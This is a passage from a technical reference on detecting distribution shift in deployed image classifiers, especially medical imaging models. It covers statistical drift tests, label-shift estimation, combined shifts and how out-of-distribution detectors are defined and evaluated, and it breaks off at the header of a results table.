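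The averages hide large differences between shifts. With 1,000 images, the KS tests on softmax outputs detected strong noise in 87% of trials and weak noise in 10%. They detected the removal of images from one class in only 40% of trials. This low rate is unsurprising, since removing all the images of one of ten classes lowers its share by only 10 percentage points, and removing a tenth of them lowers it by about 1 point.

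In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study and got detection rates that differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. Detection also depended strongly on the representation. With 1,000 images, KS tests on raw pixels never detected the adversarial changes to CIFAR-10, because they barely affect the distribution of any one pixel. In the original study, the tests on softmax outputs had detected adversarial changes in 83% of trials across the two datasets.

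Koch and colleagues ranked the tests differently using more realistic data. On 130,486 photographs of the retina, they compared a domain classifier, KS tests on softmax outputs, and MMD with a kernel that a neural network learns from the data. The "new" data contained only one subgroup of the original patients or images. Such a shift could matter in practice, since the diagnostic network's sensitivity to diabetic eye disease ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups.

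The domain classifier did best overall. With 500 training images and 500 test images from each side, it always detected a shift to lower-quality images or to patients with other eye diseases. The KS tests did equally well on the shift to other eye diseases, which plausibly affect the network's predictions. Only the domain classifier could detect a shift to female patients, and it needed 30,000 training images from each side to do so 79% of the time. Shifts to ethnic groups that were rare in the original data were easier to detect than a shift to the group that already dominated it.

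The two studies are compatible because they gave the domain classifier different amounts of data. Rabanser and colleagues had to split as few as 10 new images between training and testing, whereas Koch and colleagues trained the classifier on images that were not counted among the 500 test images. A domain classifier is therefore a good choice for a manufacturer with thousands of recent images, but not for a hospital that wants an answer from the first 100.

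More recent work suggests running tests on both embeddings and outputs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, studied chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. KS tests on softmax outputs were best at detecting changes in prevalence, but detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among X-ray patients. MMD on embeddings from self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, detected 85% of these changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. The diagnostic network's embeddings did worse, which would be expected if training had removed features its task did not need.

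On their own, the embedding tests found fewer than half of the prevalence shifts. Running both kinds of test, with a Bonferroni correction across all of them, detected more than 80% of nearly every type of shift with 1,000 images. (The pattern of results can also help to name the shift.)

The two kinds of test can disagree because an embedding can change in many directions without changing the last layer's output. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed this by moving the embeddings of chest X-rays only in directions that left every output the same. MMD raised an alarm on the embeddings in all six trials and on the logits in none. When they altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, the alarm rates across two networks were 97% for embeddings and 52% for logits. An embedding test is therefore better for detecting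 a scanner change, but its alarm is weaker evidence that the predictions have changed.

### Common errors

**An unrepresentative reference set** can cause alarms when nothing has changed since deployment. Rabanser and colleagues found that even MNIST's standard training and test sets differ significantly. The images the domain classifier was most confident about included many sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

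Pullu and colleagues found a more serious case in a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, to which they had added artificial drift. KS tests on the separate columns raised an alarm for every block, with or without drift. They attributed this to columns that resembled ID numbers, combined with a procedure that took the first rows of each block instead of a random sample. After they set its threshold using blocks without artificial drift, an approximate form of MMD detected 80% of the blocks with strong drift and raised false alarms on 3%.

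A simple precaution is to test the reference set against several other batches known to be normal. If the test flags many more than 5% of them, the reference set or the threshold needs checking. Badea and colleagues did this with unaltered X-rays and got one or two alarms in every 30 batches, close to the expected 5%.

**Correlated images** make a sample look larger than it is. If each patient contributes four nearly identical images, 1,000 images contain only about as much information as 250 independent ones. The KS threshold should be about 0.12, but the standard formula gives 0.06, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 75%.

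Permutation tests have the same problem if they shuffle images individually, because this separates images of the same patient. Keeping each patient's images together, both when sampling and when shuffling, solves this. Roschewitz and colleagues did so for mammograms by keeping the four images from each exam together and using only one exam per patient.

Very large samples make trivial differences statistically significant. With a million inputs on each side, the KS threshold is about 0.002, so a rise in prevalence from 10% to 10.3% could trigger an alarm. One remedy is to test whether the difference exceeds a tolerance instead of whether it is zero. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) develops such a test based on MMD. *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations* bases the tolerance on a performance criterion. Other methods, such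 as the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), test directly for lost accuracy.

**Repeated testing** makes a false alarm increasingly likely. A hospital that runs a test at the 5% significance level every day has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the results are independent. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test will raise an alarm if it runs for long enough, even if the model remains stable.

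If the number of tests is known in advance, the Bonferroni correction can also solve this problem. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) splits the error level among a fixed schedule of reviews. Each of 12 monthly reviews would use a level of about 0.4%, and each of 365 daily tests would use about 0.014%. A permutation test with 999 random divisions cannot reach the daily level because its smallest possible p-value is 0.1%. It would need about 7,300 divisions.

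### Sequential tests

A sequential test can check every new input indefinitely while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%. Many such tests work like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed.

Suppose the monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that each new input's OOD score will be above the reference median. It multiplies its wealth by 1.5 if the score is above the median and by 0.5 if it is below. If nothing has changed, both outcomes are equally likely, so the expected wealth stays at 1. If the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long it runs. If a shift puts 80% of scores above the median from the start, the wealth will typically reach 20 after about 16 inputs.

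Fixed bets of this size would work badly if the shift came later. After 100 ordinary inputs, with 50 wins and 50 losses, the wealth would be less than a millionth of its starting value. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) therefore start with a bet of zero and adjust its size and direction based on the results so far. The guarantee still holds because each bet depends only on earlier inputs.

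The reference median is also only an estimate. If it happens to be too low, more than half of all ordinary inputs will score above it, and the wealth will grow without any shift. Kuang and Xia correct for this by ranking each new score among n fixed reference scores and calculating the exact odds of each rank when nothing has changed:

probability that input t has rank j = (1 + number of earlier inputs with rank j) / (n + t)

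With 99 reference scores, there are 100 possible ranks, all equally likely for the first input. If 70 of the first 100 inputs fall in the upper 50 ranks, the probability that the next one does is (50 + 70) / 200, or 60%. The monitor must then bet at these odds instead of 50%. This correction prevents false alarms but also makes real shifts harder to detect. The researchers prove that a reference set of fixed size limits the power of any test that makes no assumptions about the distribution.

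Some earlier methods add each new input to the reference set. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains the drawback, which is that inputs from after the shift gradually enter the reference set and make later ones look normal. An early shift is especially easy to miss, because shifted inputs soon make up much of the set. Keeping the reference set fixed avoids this. (*WATCH* (2025) takes another approach, using weighted-conformal monitoring.)

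The guarantee of Kuang and Xia's test also requires the inputs to be independent. If a hospital takes several images of each patient, a simple solution is to combine each patient's images into one score before placing a bet.

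## Telling label shift from covariate shift

Suppose a test for pneumonia flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, the test flags 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17% of all patients. One month, it flags 31%. Prevalence may have risen to 30%, since 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%. Or prevalence may still be 10%, and a new scanner may have made more healthy lungs look diseased. A false-positive rate of about 26% would then also give 31%.

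A third possibility is that the hospital now sees more people who test positive, but the chance of disease given each test result hasn't changed. Prevalence would then be about 16%.

| Explanation | Prevalence | Sick, if flagged | Sick, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change (17% flagged) | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Prevalence rose | 30% | 77% | 9% |
| The scanner raised false positives | 10% | 26% | 3% |
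| More people test positive, same risk per result | 16% | 47% | 2% |

The last row shows a covariate shift even if we treat the test result as the input. The new scanner may cause a covariate shift in the images, but not in the test results, because it changes the chance of disease given a positive result, as in the earlier example of the two lung shadows.

Correcting for the wrong cause can do more harm than doing nothing. If staff wrongly blame prevalence, they will tell flagged patients that they have a 77% chance of pneumonia when the real figure is 26%, which is a larger error than keeping the old figure of 47%. If they wrongly blame the scanner, they may raise the test's threshold until it flags 17% of patients again. If 30% of patients are now sick, the test will then miss at least 43% of the sick patients, up from 20%.

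The explanations differ even more when a disease is rare. Lipton and colleagues imagine a network that predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients for several months, then in 5% in January. Suppose the network's sensitivity is 80% and prevalence used to be 0.1%. If only prevalence has changed, it is now about 6%, and nearly everyone the network flags is sick. If instead a scanner has raised the false-positive rate from 0.02% to 4.9%, fewer than 2% of flagged patients are sick.

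### Estimating prevalence without labels

If we assume that only prevalence has changed, we can calculate the new prevalence from the network's predictions. The oldest method uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the network predicts each class for members of each true class:

share predicted as class i = sum over all classes j of P(predicted i | true j) × q(j)

Here q(j) is the new prevalence of class j. The new data give the left-hand side, and labelled examples from before the shift give the probabilities on the right, so we can solve the equations for q. With two classes, the solution is:

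prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the pneumonia test, this gives (31% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 30%. Lipton and colleagues found after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966. They contributed proofs of its error bounds and applied it to neural networks.

The method requires that the images within each class have the same distribution as in the training data, that the training data include every class, and that the confusion matrix be invertible. The network doesn't have to be accurate, but a better network gives a more precise estimate. With 1,000 patients, the flag rate of 31% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7 gives a standard error of 2 points for the prevalence. For a poor test with a sensitivity of 55% and a false-positive rate of 45%, we would divide by 0.1,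 and the standard error would be about 16 points.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the network's probabilities instead of its predicted classes. Their method is a form of expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between two calculations:

1. Start with the training prevalence p(k) as the estimate of the new prevalence q(k).
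2. For each new input, multiply the network's probability for each class k by q(k) / p(k), then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.
3. Average these adjusted probabilities over all the new inputs, and use the averages as the new estimate of q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the pneumonia example, a positive result originally means a 47% chance of disease and a negative result means 2.4%. With 31% of patients flagged, the average predicted probability is 16%. Adjusting the probabilities to a prevalence of 16% raises the average to 22%, and repeating the adjustment with each new average gives 25%, 28% and eventually 30%.

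To test the method, the researchers trained a small neural network on 1,000 artificial cases, half from each of two classes. They then applied it to sets of 1,000 new cases with different proportions of the two classes. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| True share of the first class | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy without adjustment | Accuracy after EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
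| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% |

Both methods underestimated how far the proportions had moved from 50%. The confusion matrix method probably did so partly because the researchers computed the matrix on the training data, where networks make fewer mistakes than on new data. Computing the matrix on labelled examples that the network has not seen is safer.

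EM depends on calibrated probabilities: of the cases given a 70% probability of belonging to a class, about 70% should belong to it. Modern networks are often miscalibrated. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) corrects them by dividing all the logits by one constant and adding a separate constant for each class, fitting these constants to labelled validation data. In its experiments, EM without this correction did worse than methods like the confusion matrix, but could do better than them once corrected.

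A more recent method is class probability matching, which Wen, Betken and Hang (2024) introduced in *Class Probability Matching with Calibrated Networks for Label Shift Adaptation*. It looks for the ratios w_k = q(k) / p(k) that satisfy one equation per class:

p(k) = average over the new inputs of p(k|x) / [sum of w_j p(j|x) over all classes j]

Under label shift, the sum in brackets is how many times as common the input x has become. Dividing by it undoes the shift, so the average should return to the old prevalence. In the example, positive results have become 31/17 = 1.82 times as common and negative results 0.83 times as common. With the correct ratios, the equation for pneumonia gives 0.31 × 47% / 1.82 + 0.69 × 2.4% / 0.83 = 10%, the old prevalence.

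All three methods assume that p(x|y) is fixed, and so do newer ones such as the estimator in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). If the scanner caused the extra positive results, all three would still estimate a prevalence of 30%. A significance test for a change in prevalence has the same weakness. Saerens and colleagues propose a likelihood-ratio test, which detected every change in their artificial data and raised no false alarms. But with 310 positive results among 1,000 patients, its statistic would be about 118, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84, whether the prevalence had changed or the scanner had caused the extra positives.

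### What unlabelled data can rule out

A single flag rate can't distinguish between the explanations, but a more detailed output sometimes can. Suppose the pneumonia test gives each patient a low, medium or high score, and flags those with a high score.

| Patients | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Sick | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Everyone, at 10% prevalence | 64% | 19% | 17% |
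| Everyone, at 30% prevalence | 52% | 17% | 31% |
| Everyone, at 10% prevalence with a new scanner | 46% | 23% | 31% |

If only prevalence has changed and 31% of scores are high, then 17% must be medium. The scanner in the last row raises the medium share to 23%. With 1,000 patients, the difference is about five standard errors, so a change in prevalence alone is a poor explanation.

Unlabelled data can rule out label shift but can't confirm it, because covariate shift could have produced the same data. If 17% of scores are medium, prevalence may have risen, but a different scanner could also have changed the healthy patients' scores in exactly the way needed to produce the same totals. Covariate shift allows any change in p(x), as long as the new data contain only kinds of input that could have occurred before, so unlabelled data can never rule it out.

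When the data fit a label shift, we can still argue that a scanner is unlikely to produce the same pattern by coincidence. This argument gets stronger as we compare more features, because the scanner's effect would have to match that of a change in prevalence in all of them. Embeddings provide hundreds of features to compare.

### Matching the prevalence and testing again

Roschewitz and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for medical images. It needs a labelled reference set but no labels for the new data:

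1. **Detect a shift.** Compare the new images with the reference set, using KS tests on the softmax outputs and MMD on embeddings from a self-supervised encoder. Stop if no difference is significant after a Bonferroni correction.
2. **Estimate the new prevalence.** Use class probability matching to find w_k = (share of class k in the new data) / (share of class k in the reference set), then multiply each ratio by the reference share.
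3. **Resample the reference set** so that its classes have the estimated proportions.
4. **Repeat the embedding test.** If the difference is no longer significant, attribute the shift to prevalence.
5. **Otherwise, repeat the output tests.** If the outputs differed before resampling but no longer do, conclude that prevalence and image characteristics have both changed. If not, conclude that there is only a covariate shift.

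The paper's definition of the ratio in step 2 is inverted, with the reference share in the numerator, although its later formulas use the ratio as given here. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, the correct ratio is 3. The inverted ratio would be one third, and multiplying 10% by it would give an estimated prevalence of about 3%.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 reference X-rays, including 100 from patients with pneumonia, and estimates that prevalence has risen to 30%. To match that prevalence, it could keep all 100 pneumonia images and a random 233 of the others. If the embeddings of the new images match those of this smaller set, a rise in prevalence is enough to explain the change. If the new images are also grainier, the embeddings should still differ.

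### How well the procedure works

The researchers tested the procedure on four collections of images:

- **RSNA Pneumonia** contains chest X-rays that radiologists had checked for signs of pneumonia.
- **PadChest** contains chest X-rays from two models of scanner.
- **EMBED** contains mammograms from six models of scanner, and the task was to grade breast density on a four-class scale.
- **RETINA** combines three sets of eye photographs from India, France and the United States, some of which people took with phones.

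They created prevalence shifts by sampling different proportions of each class, and covariate shifts by sampling different proportions of women or different mixes of scanners or source datasets. They repeated each test 200 times. The reference sets had 1,000 or 2,000 images, except for mammograms, where they had 1,000 exams of four images each.

All the task networks were ResNet-50s. For the embedding test, the researchers compared the task network with an untrained network, a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and two self-supervised networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on medical images of the relevant type. They also tried RetFound, a large self-supervised model for eye images. They reduced every embedding to 32 numbers before running the MMD test.

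With 250 mammography exams, the output tests detected 25% of scanner changes, while every embedding test except the one on the untrained network detected at least 80%. The self-supervised ImageNet network sometimes did better than the one trained on medical images, so a hospital could use an existing encoder instead of training its own.

The next table shows how often the full procedure both detected a shift and correctly identified its type. "Acquisition" means a change in the mix of scanners or source datasets.

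| Shift | New images | Correct, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Acquisition | 500 (250 exams for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence with a covariate shift | 1,000 | 85% |

The procedure's accuracy on mixed shifts varied widely between datasets. When prevalence and acquisition changed together, the procedure was right 100% of the time for eye photographs, 79% for mammograms and 77% for PadChest. When prevalence changed together with the proportion of women, it was right 97% of the time for RSNA Pneumonia and 75% for PadChest.

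These results show that the approach works well when its assumptions hold. The simulated changes in prevalence were pure label shifts, because sampling more images from a class doesn't change what the images in that class look like. A real winter outbreak may involve a different infection or bring in sicker patients, which would change p(x|y) as well as p(y).

The procedure can also mislabel a scanner change as a mixed shift. In the opening example, the scanner changes the embeddings, so they still differ from the reference set's after resampling. But resampling to the false estimate of 30% prevalence makes the reference set's flag rate match the new one. If the output test used only flag rates, the procedure would report that prevalence had changed too. Comparing the whole distribution of softmax probabilities makes this mistake less likely but still possible. A "mixed" result is therefore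 good evidence of a covariate shift but weaker evidence of a change in prevalence.

The opposite mistake can happen in step 4, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference. If a scanner change clearly affects the outputs but only slightly affects the embeddings, the output tests will detect a shift but the embedding test may not. In that case, the procedure will attribute the shift to a change in prevalence.

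The reliability of a verdict also depends on how common each kind of shift is. Suppose 90 of every 100 shifts at a hospital are acquisition shifts and 10 are changes in prevalence. At the rates above for 500 images, the procedure would correctly identify 8.5 of the 10 changes in prevalence and misclassify or miss about 10 of the 90 acquisition shifts. If it attributed all of those 10 to prevalence, fewer than half of its "prevalence" verdicts would be right. This is the worst case, since some of the errors would be missed shifts or verdicts of "mixed".

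Roschewitz and colleagues note that the procedure can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, since both count as covariate shift. They suggest combining the procedure with records such as patients' ages. A record of when the hospital replaced a scanner would also be useful. But records alone would miss undocumented changes, and they wouldn't reveal a change in prevalence.

A few labels can distinguish between explanations that fit the unlabelled data equally well. In the pneumonia example, suppose doctors check the diagnoses of 50 patients chosen at random from those the test flagged. On average, 39 will be sick if prevalence rose, 13 if the scanner raised false positives, and 24 if more people test positive but a positive result carries the same risk as before. Each count has a standard deviation of only 3 to 3.5 patients, so the result will usually point clearly to one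 explanation.

### Two monitors for detecting concept shift

Detecting a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged requires labels. *WATCH* therefore runs two sequential tests side by side. One uses only the inputs and checks whether new ones are unusually far from, or close to, their nearest neighbours in earlier data. The other uses labels as they arrive and checks how the model's errors on new cases rank among its errors on earlier ones.

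Since a covariate shift can change the errors by itself, the second test gives each earlier case a weight:

weight of x = (how common x is in the new data) / (how common x is in the old data)

The method estimates these weights with a domain classifier. It starts to use them when the inputs-only test finds a shift.

Suppose a model that predicts a patient's risk is off by 1 point for each of 90 young patients and by 5 points for each of 10 old ones. If half of the new patients are old, half of the new errors will be 5 points, compared with 10% before. An unweighted test would soon raise an alarm. If the test instead weights each of the original old patients by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each of the young ones by 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56, errors of 5 points make up half of the total weight, so the new errors are no longer surprising.

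If the second test still raises an alarm, either p(y|x) has changed or the weights are wrong. No weights can help if the new data include a kind of patient that the old data lacked. The paper uses the inputs-only test to choose between these explanations, and illustrates the outcomes with a model that predicts the risk of sepsis from age:

| Inputs-only test | Test with labels | Diagnosis | Example |
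|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No shift detected | The same patients as before |
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift | More young adults, whom the training data represent well |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift | Patients much older than those in the training data |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift | A new microbe that is especially severe in children |

In experiments with data from a US survey of medical spending, the weighted test raised no alarm about a harmless covariate shift, but an unweighted test did. On three datasets, the weighted test detected concept shifts after an average of 116, 190 and 173 new cases, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for a sequential test that directly tracked how often the true value fell outside the model's prediction interval. In one scenario of each kind, the two tests together gave the expected diagnosis when their behaviour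 was averaged over 200 runs, but this doesn't show how often a single run would have been right.

The table has no row for label shift. A rise in prevalence usually changes both p(x) and p(y|x), so both tests may raise an alarm, and the label shift will then be misdiagnosed as "extreme covariate shift". A concept shift combined with a covariate shift can be misdiagnosed the same way. The two tests are therefore best at recognizing a concept shift that occurs alone.

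The labels used in the second test also allow a direct check for label shift. If the class proportions have changed but the embeddings within each class have not, label shift is a good explanation. The main obstacle is the delay in getting labels. A hospital may learn within days whether a patient has sepsis, but it can take years to learn whether a screening test missed a cancer.

### Shifts that fit no pure type

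Many real shifts are neither pure label shifts nor pure covariate shifts. One way to describe a combination is as a label shift followed by a covariate shift:

new p(x, y) = old p(x, y) × g(y) × h(x)

Here g changes how common each class is and h changes how common each input is. If g is 1 for every class, the formula describes a pure covariate shift, and if h is 1 for every input, it describes a pure label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* shows that any shift of this form can also be described in the reverse order, as a covariate shift followed by a label shift.

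Without further assumptions, unlabelled data can't determine g and h. In the pneumonia example, suppose a label shift first raises prevalence from 10% to 20%, so that the test flags 24% of patients. A covariate shift then raises the flag rate to 31% without changing the chance of disease given each test result, which brings prevalence to 24%. By choosing a different initial label shift, we could get any final prevalence between 0% and 100% with the same 31% flag rate.

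Chen and colleagues propose a more restrictive assumption called sparse joint shift. The labels and a few features may change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features must stay the same once we know the label and the values of those few:

p(other features | shifted features, y) stays the same

Sparse joint shift includes label shift as the case in which no features shift. But as Tasche explains in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023), it also allows p(x), p(y), p(y|x) and p(x|y) to change all at once.

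Chen and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts whether people will test positive for COVID-19. In the original data, 40% of both younger and older people test positive. In the new data, which simulate a variant more harmful to older people, 50% of younger people and 80% of older people test positive. This isn't covariate shift, because people with the same features now have a different chance of testing positive. It isn't label shift either, because the mix of ages among positive cases has changed. If the two age groups are the same size, older people's share of those cases rises from 50% to 62%.

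Age explains the shift here, but its distribution has not changed, and the distributions of most other features have. Looking for features whose distributions have changed would therefore be misleading. The model's accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points. A method that assumes label shift estimated a fall of 26.3 points, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6. SEES, the researchers' own method, correctly identified age and estimated a fall of 16.7 points.

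SEES weights the old labelled examples so that their features have the same distribution as those of the new, unlabelled examples. The weights can depend only on the label and a small number of features, and SEES searches for the features that give the best match. It then uses the weighted examples to estimate the model's accuracy on the new data.

This has a unique solution only if the features that don't shift differ enough between the classes to reveal the new class proportions. The number of shifting features also has to be small, since the guarantee fails if more than half of all features can shift. On three datasets with real differences between states or years, the better of two versions of SEES typically misestimated the change in accuracy by 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the label-shift method and 3.4 to 5.2 for the covariate-shift method. Under pure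 label shift, SEES did slightly worse than the method designed for it.

Sparse joint shift is a more natural assumption for tables of named features than for embeddings. Age is a single column in a table, but a change in patients' ages or a new scanner may affect many of an embedding's coordinates. For medical images, the method may therefore work better on recorded facts such as age, sex and scanner model, together with the network's prediction for each image.

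## What OOD detectors respond to, and what they should flag

Researchers agree that an OOD detector should flag inputs from new classes, because any class the network predicts for them will be wrong. They disagree about whether it should flag covariate-shifted inputs from known classes. Suppose a hospital's new scanner produces grainier X-rays, but the network still diagnoses most of them correctly. A detector that flags every grainy image would detect a real change, but it would also interrupt many correct diagnoses.

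### Three policies for shifted inputs

A detector could accept every input from a known class, flag every shifted input, or flag only the inputs that the network gets wrong. The table shows what each policy requires.

| Input | Accept known classes | Flag any shift | Flag errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph, classified correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary photograph, misclassified | Accept | Accept | Flag |
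| Sketch of a known class, classified correctly | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Sketch of a known class, misclassified | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| New class | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should flag new classes but accept known classes even under covariate shift, because a main goal of machine learning is to generalize beyond the training distribution. In one of their tests, a network learns to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, and the detector should accept chest X-rays from two other sources but flag CT scans and X-rays of bones. This policy suits people who are looking for new classes, such as biologists who want to collect pictures of unfamiliar species, but it is risky if the network classifies the shifted inputs poorly.

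*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should find covariate shifts because these shifts can make a network's outputs unreliable. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned to recognize other cars in daylight. The objects are still familiar at night, but the system may perform worse. Flagging every shifted input suits a technician who needs to know that a camera or its surroundings have changed, and tasks in which a mistake is far worse than having a person check the input.

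Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), propose flagging an input only if the network in use would misclassify it, which they call "model-specific" detection and most other work calls failure detection. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, also argue for testing detectors on failures of every kind, because it is unrealistic to assume that only new classes cause them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) take a similar view in *Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need*. Flagging only the inputs that the network would misclassify suits a system that makes decisions and hands uncertain cases to a person.

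Averly and Chao show that the other two policies follow from extreme assumptions about the network. Accepting every input from a known class would be right if the network never misclassified one, and flagging every shifted input would be right if the network were perfect on ordinary inputs and always wrong on shifted ones. Real networks lie in between, as the next table shows. CLIP is a family of networks trained on images paired with text. These networks can classify an image by comparing it with the class names.

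| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | CLIP ResNet-50 accuracy | CLIP ViT-L/14 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 72.4% | 59.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 35.5% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 36.2% | 60.6% | 87.7% |

An ideal failure detector would therefore reject 64% of the renditions for the ordinary ResNet-50 but only 12% for the largest CLIP network. Whether it should reject a given painting depends on which network classifies it.

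Photographs taken with a real camera support the same conclusion. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and took 202,000 photographs of them, varying the room lighting and the camera's settings. With each of three detectors, the photographs' scores covered the whole range between those of ordinary pictures and those of unfamiliar textures. Any threshold between the two extremes would accept some of the photographs and reject others. The researchers conclude that the model-specific definition fits such data better. Some photographs had lost the essential features of the object, and it makes little sense to require a detector to accept a nearly black picture because its label is "dog".

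Failure detection also has a limit, because some errors look exactly like correct predictions. In the earlier example, patients with the same X-ray image have a 50% chance of pneumonia, so the network gives them all the same answer and is wrong about half of them. Under the definition, the detector should flag that half and accept the rest, which is impossible because the images are identical. The flagged inputs also include ordinary mistakes, shifted images and new classes, so someone who wants only the new classes must still sort them.

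### What happens when a test includes shifted images

For years, most tests of OOD detectors left out shifted images of known classes. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of including them, using a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. In the usual test, the energy score distinguished MNIST digits from pictures of letters with an AUROC of 99.7%. When the researchers added digits from house numbers and scanned mail and counted them as in-distribution, the AUROC fell to 25.5%.

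The added images made up 78% of all the digits, so this result implies an AUROC of only about 5% for letters against the added digits alone. The detector nearly always ranked a digit in a new style as more unusual than a letter in a familiar one. (A network that has seen only handwritten digits may misread many house numbers, in which case some of these alarms would be useful.)

A second experiment used only the mean and standard deviation of each group of activations in the network's first layer. These statistics describe an image's style, such as its contrast, and contain little information about what it shows. A score based on them distinguished MNIST digits from letters with an AUROC of 99.8%, slightly better than the energy score. A high AUROC on the usual test is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognize a new class.

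The researchers' own score, SEM, tries to cancel the effect of style:

SEM = log p(last-layer features) − log p(first-layer statistics)

The last-layer features contain information about both class and style. SEM subtracts the log probability of the style statistics from that of the features, which leaves only the part that depends on class if class and style are independent. A higher SEM means a more familiar image, unlike a higher energy or distance. With the added digits in the test, SEM raised the AUROC for letters to 96.7%.

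But style can also be a useful clue to the class. In the usual test, without the added digits, SEM distinguished MNIST digits from photographs of textures with an AUROC of only 77%, compared with 99.9% for energy. Its advantage was smaller on more complex images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on similar images of new classes, SEM averaged 75.7%, compared with 71.6% for maximum softmax probability.

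### ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes in a familiar style

If style can dominate a score, a fair test of new-class detection needs images of new classes that otherwise resemble the training data. *ImageNet-OOD* introduced a dataset for this purpose. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 21,000 classes that includes the 1,000 classes of standard ImageNet. The same procedure produced both collections, so their images have a similar style.

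The difficulty is that many of the other classes contain known objects under a different name. ImageNet-21K takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific. The researchers used this arrangement to remove four groups:

1. **Known classes and their relatives.** "Frozen dessert" isn't a standard ImageNet class, but it includes ice cream, which is. They removed every class above or below a known one in WordNet.
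2. **All living things.** Pictures of herbivores include cattle, a known class, but WordNet doesn't list cattle as a kind of herbivore.
3. **Classes that a broader reading of a known class would cover.** A cat is an example if the network has learned only to tell dogs from vehicles.
4. **Classes that look the same as a known one.** People can hardly tell a viola from a violin in a photograph, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver.

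The last step required human judgement. Checking each of the 5,074 remaining classes against all 1,000 known ones would have taken about 5 million comparisons, so the researchers compared only classes that share a direct parent in WordNet, as microwaves and ovens do. This left 13,831 pairs. They spent 20 hours choosing classes and another 6 removing mislabelled images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors.

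Removing all living things made ImageNet-OOD cleaner but narrower. It can't be used to test how well a detector would flag a new animal species, even though many of the known classes are animals.

### New styles set off more alarms than new classes

The study compared nine scores, introduced between 2016 and 2023, on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Maximum softmax probability, energy, ViM, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance appear earlier in this reference. Max-Logit uses the largest logit, and Max-Cosine uses the largest cosine similarity between the embedding and a class's weights. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing a score, and ASH-B removes most of the smaller ones.

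The table gives average AUROCs. OpenImage-O is an older dataset of images from new classes, which people selected from a different photo collection. In the renditions and sketches columns, the detector should rank ImageNet-OOD images as more unusual than pictures of known classes in a new style. In the last column, it should flag both ImageNet-OOD images and misclassified ordinary images.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against renditions | ImageNet-OOD against sketches | Failure detection |
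|---|---|---|---|---|---|
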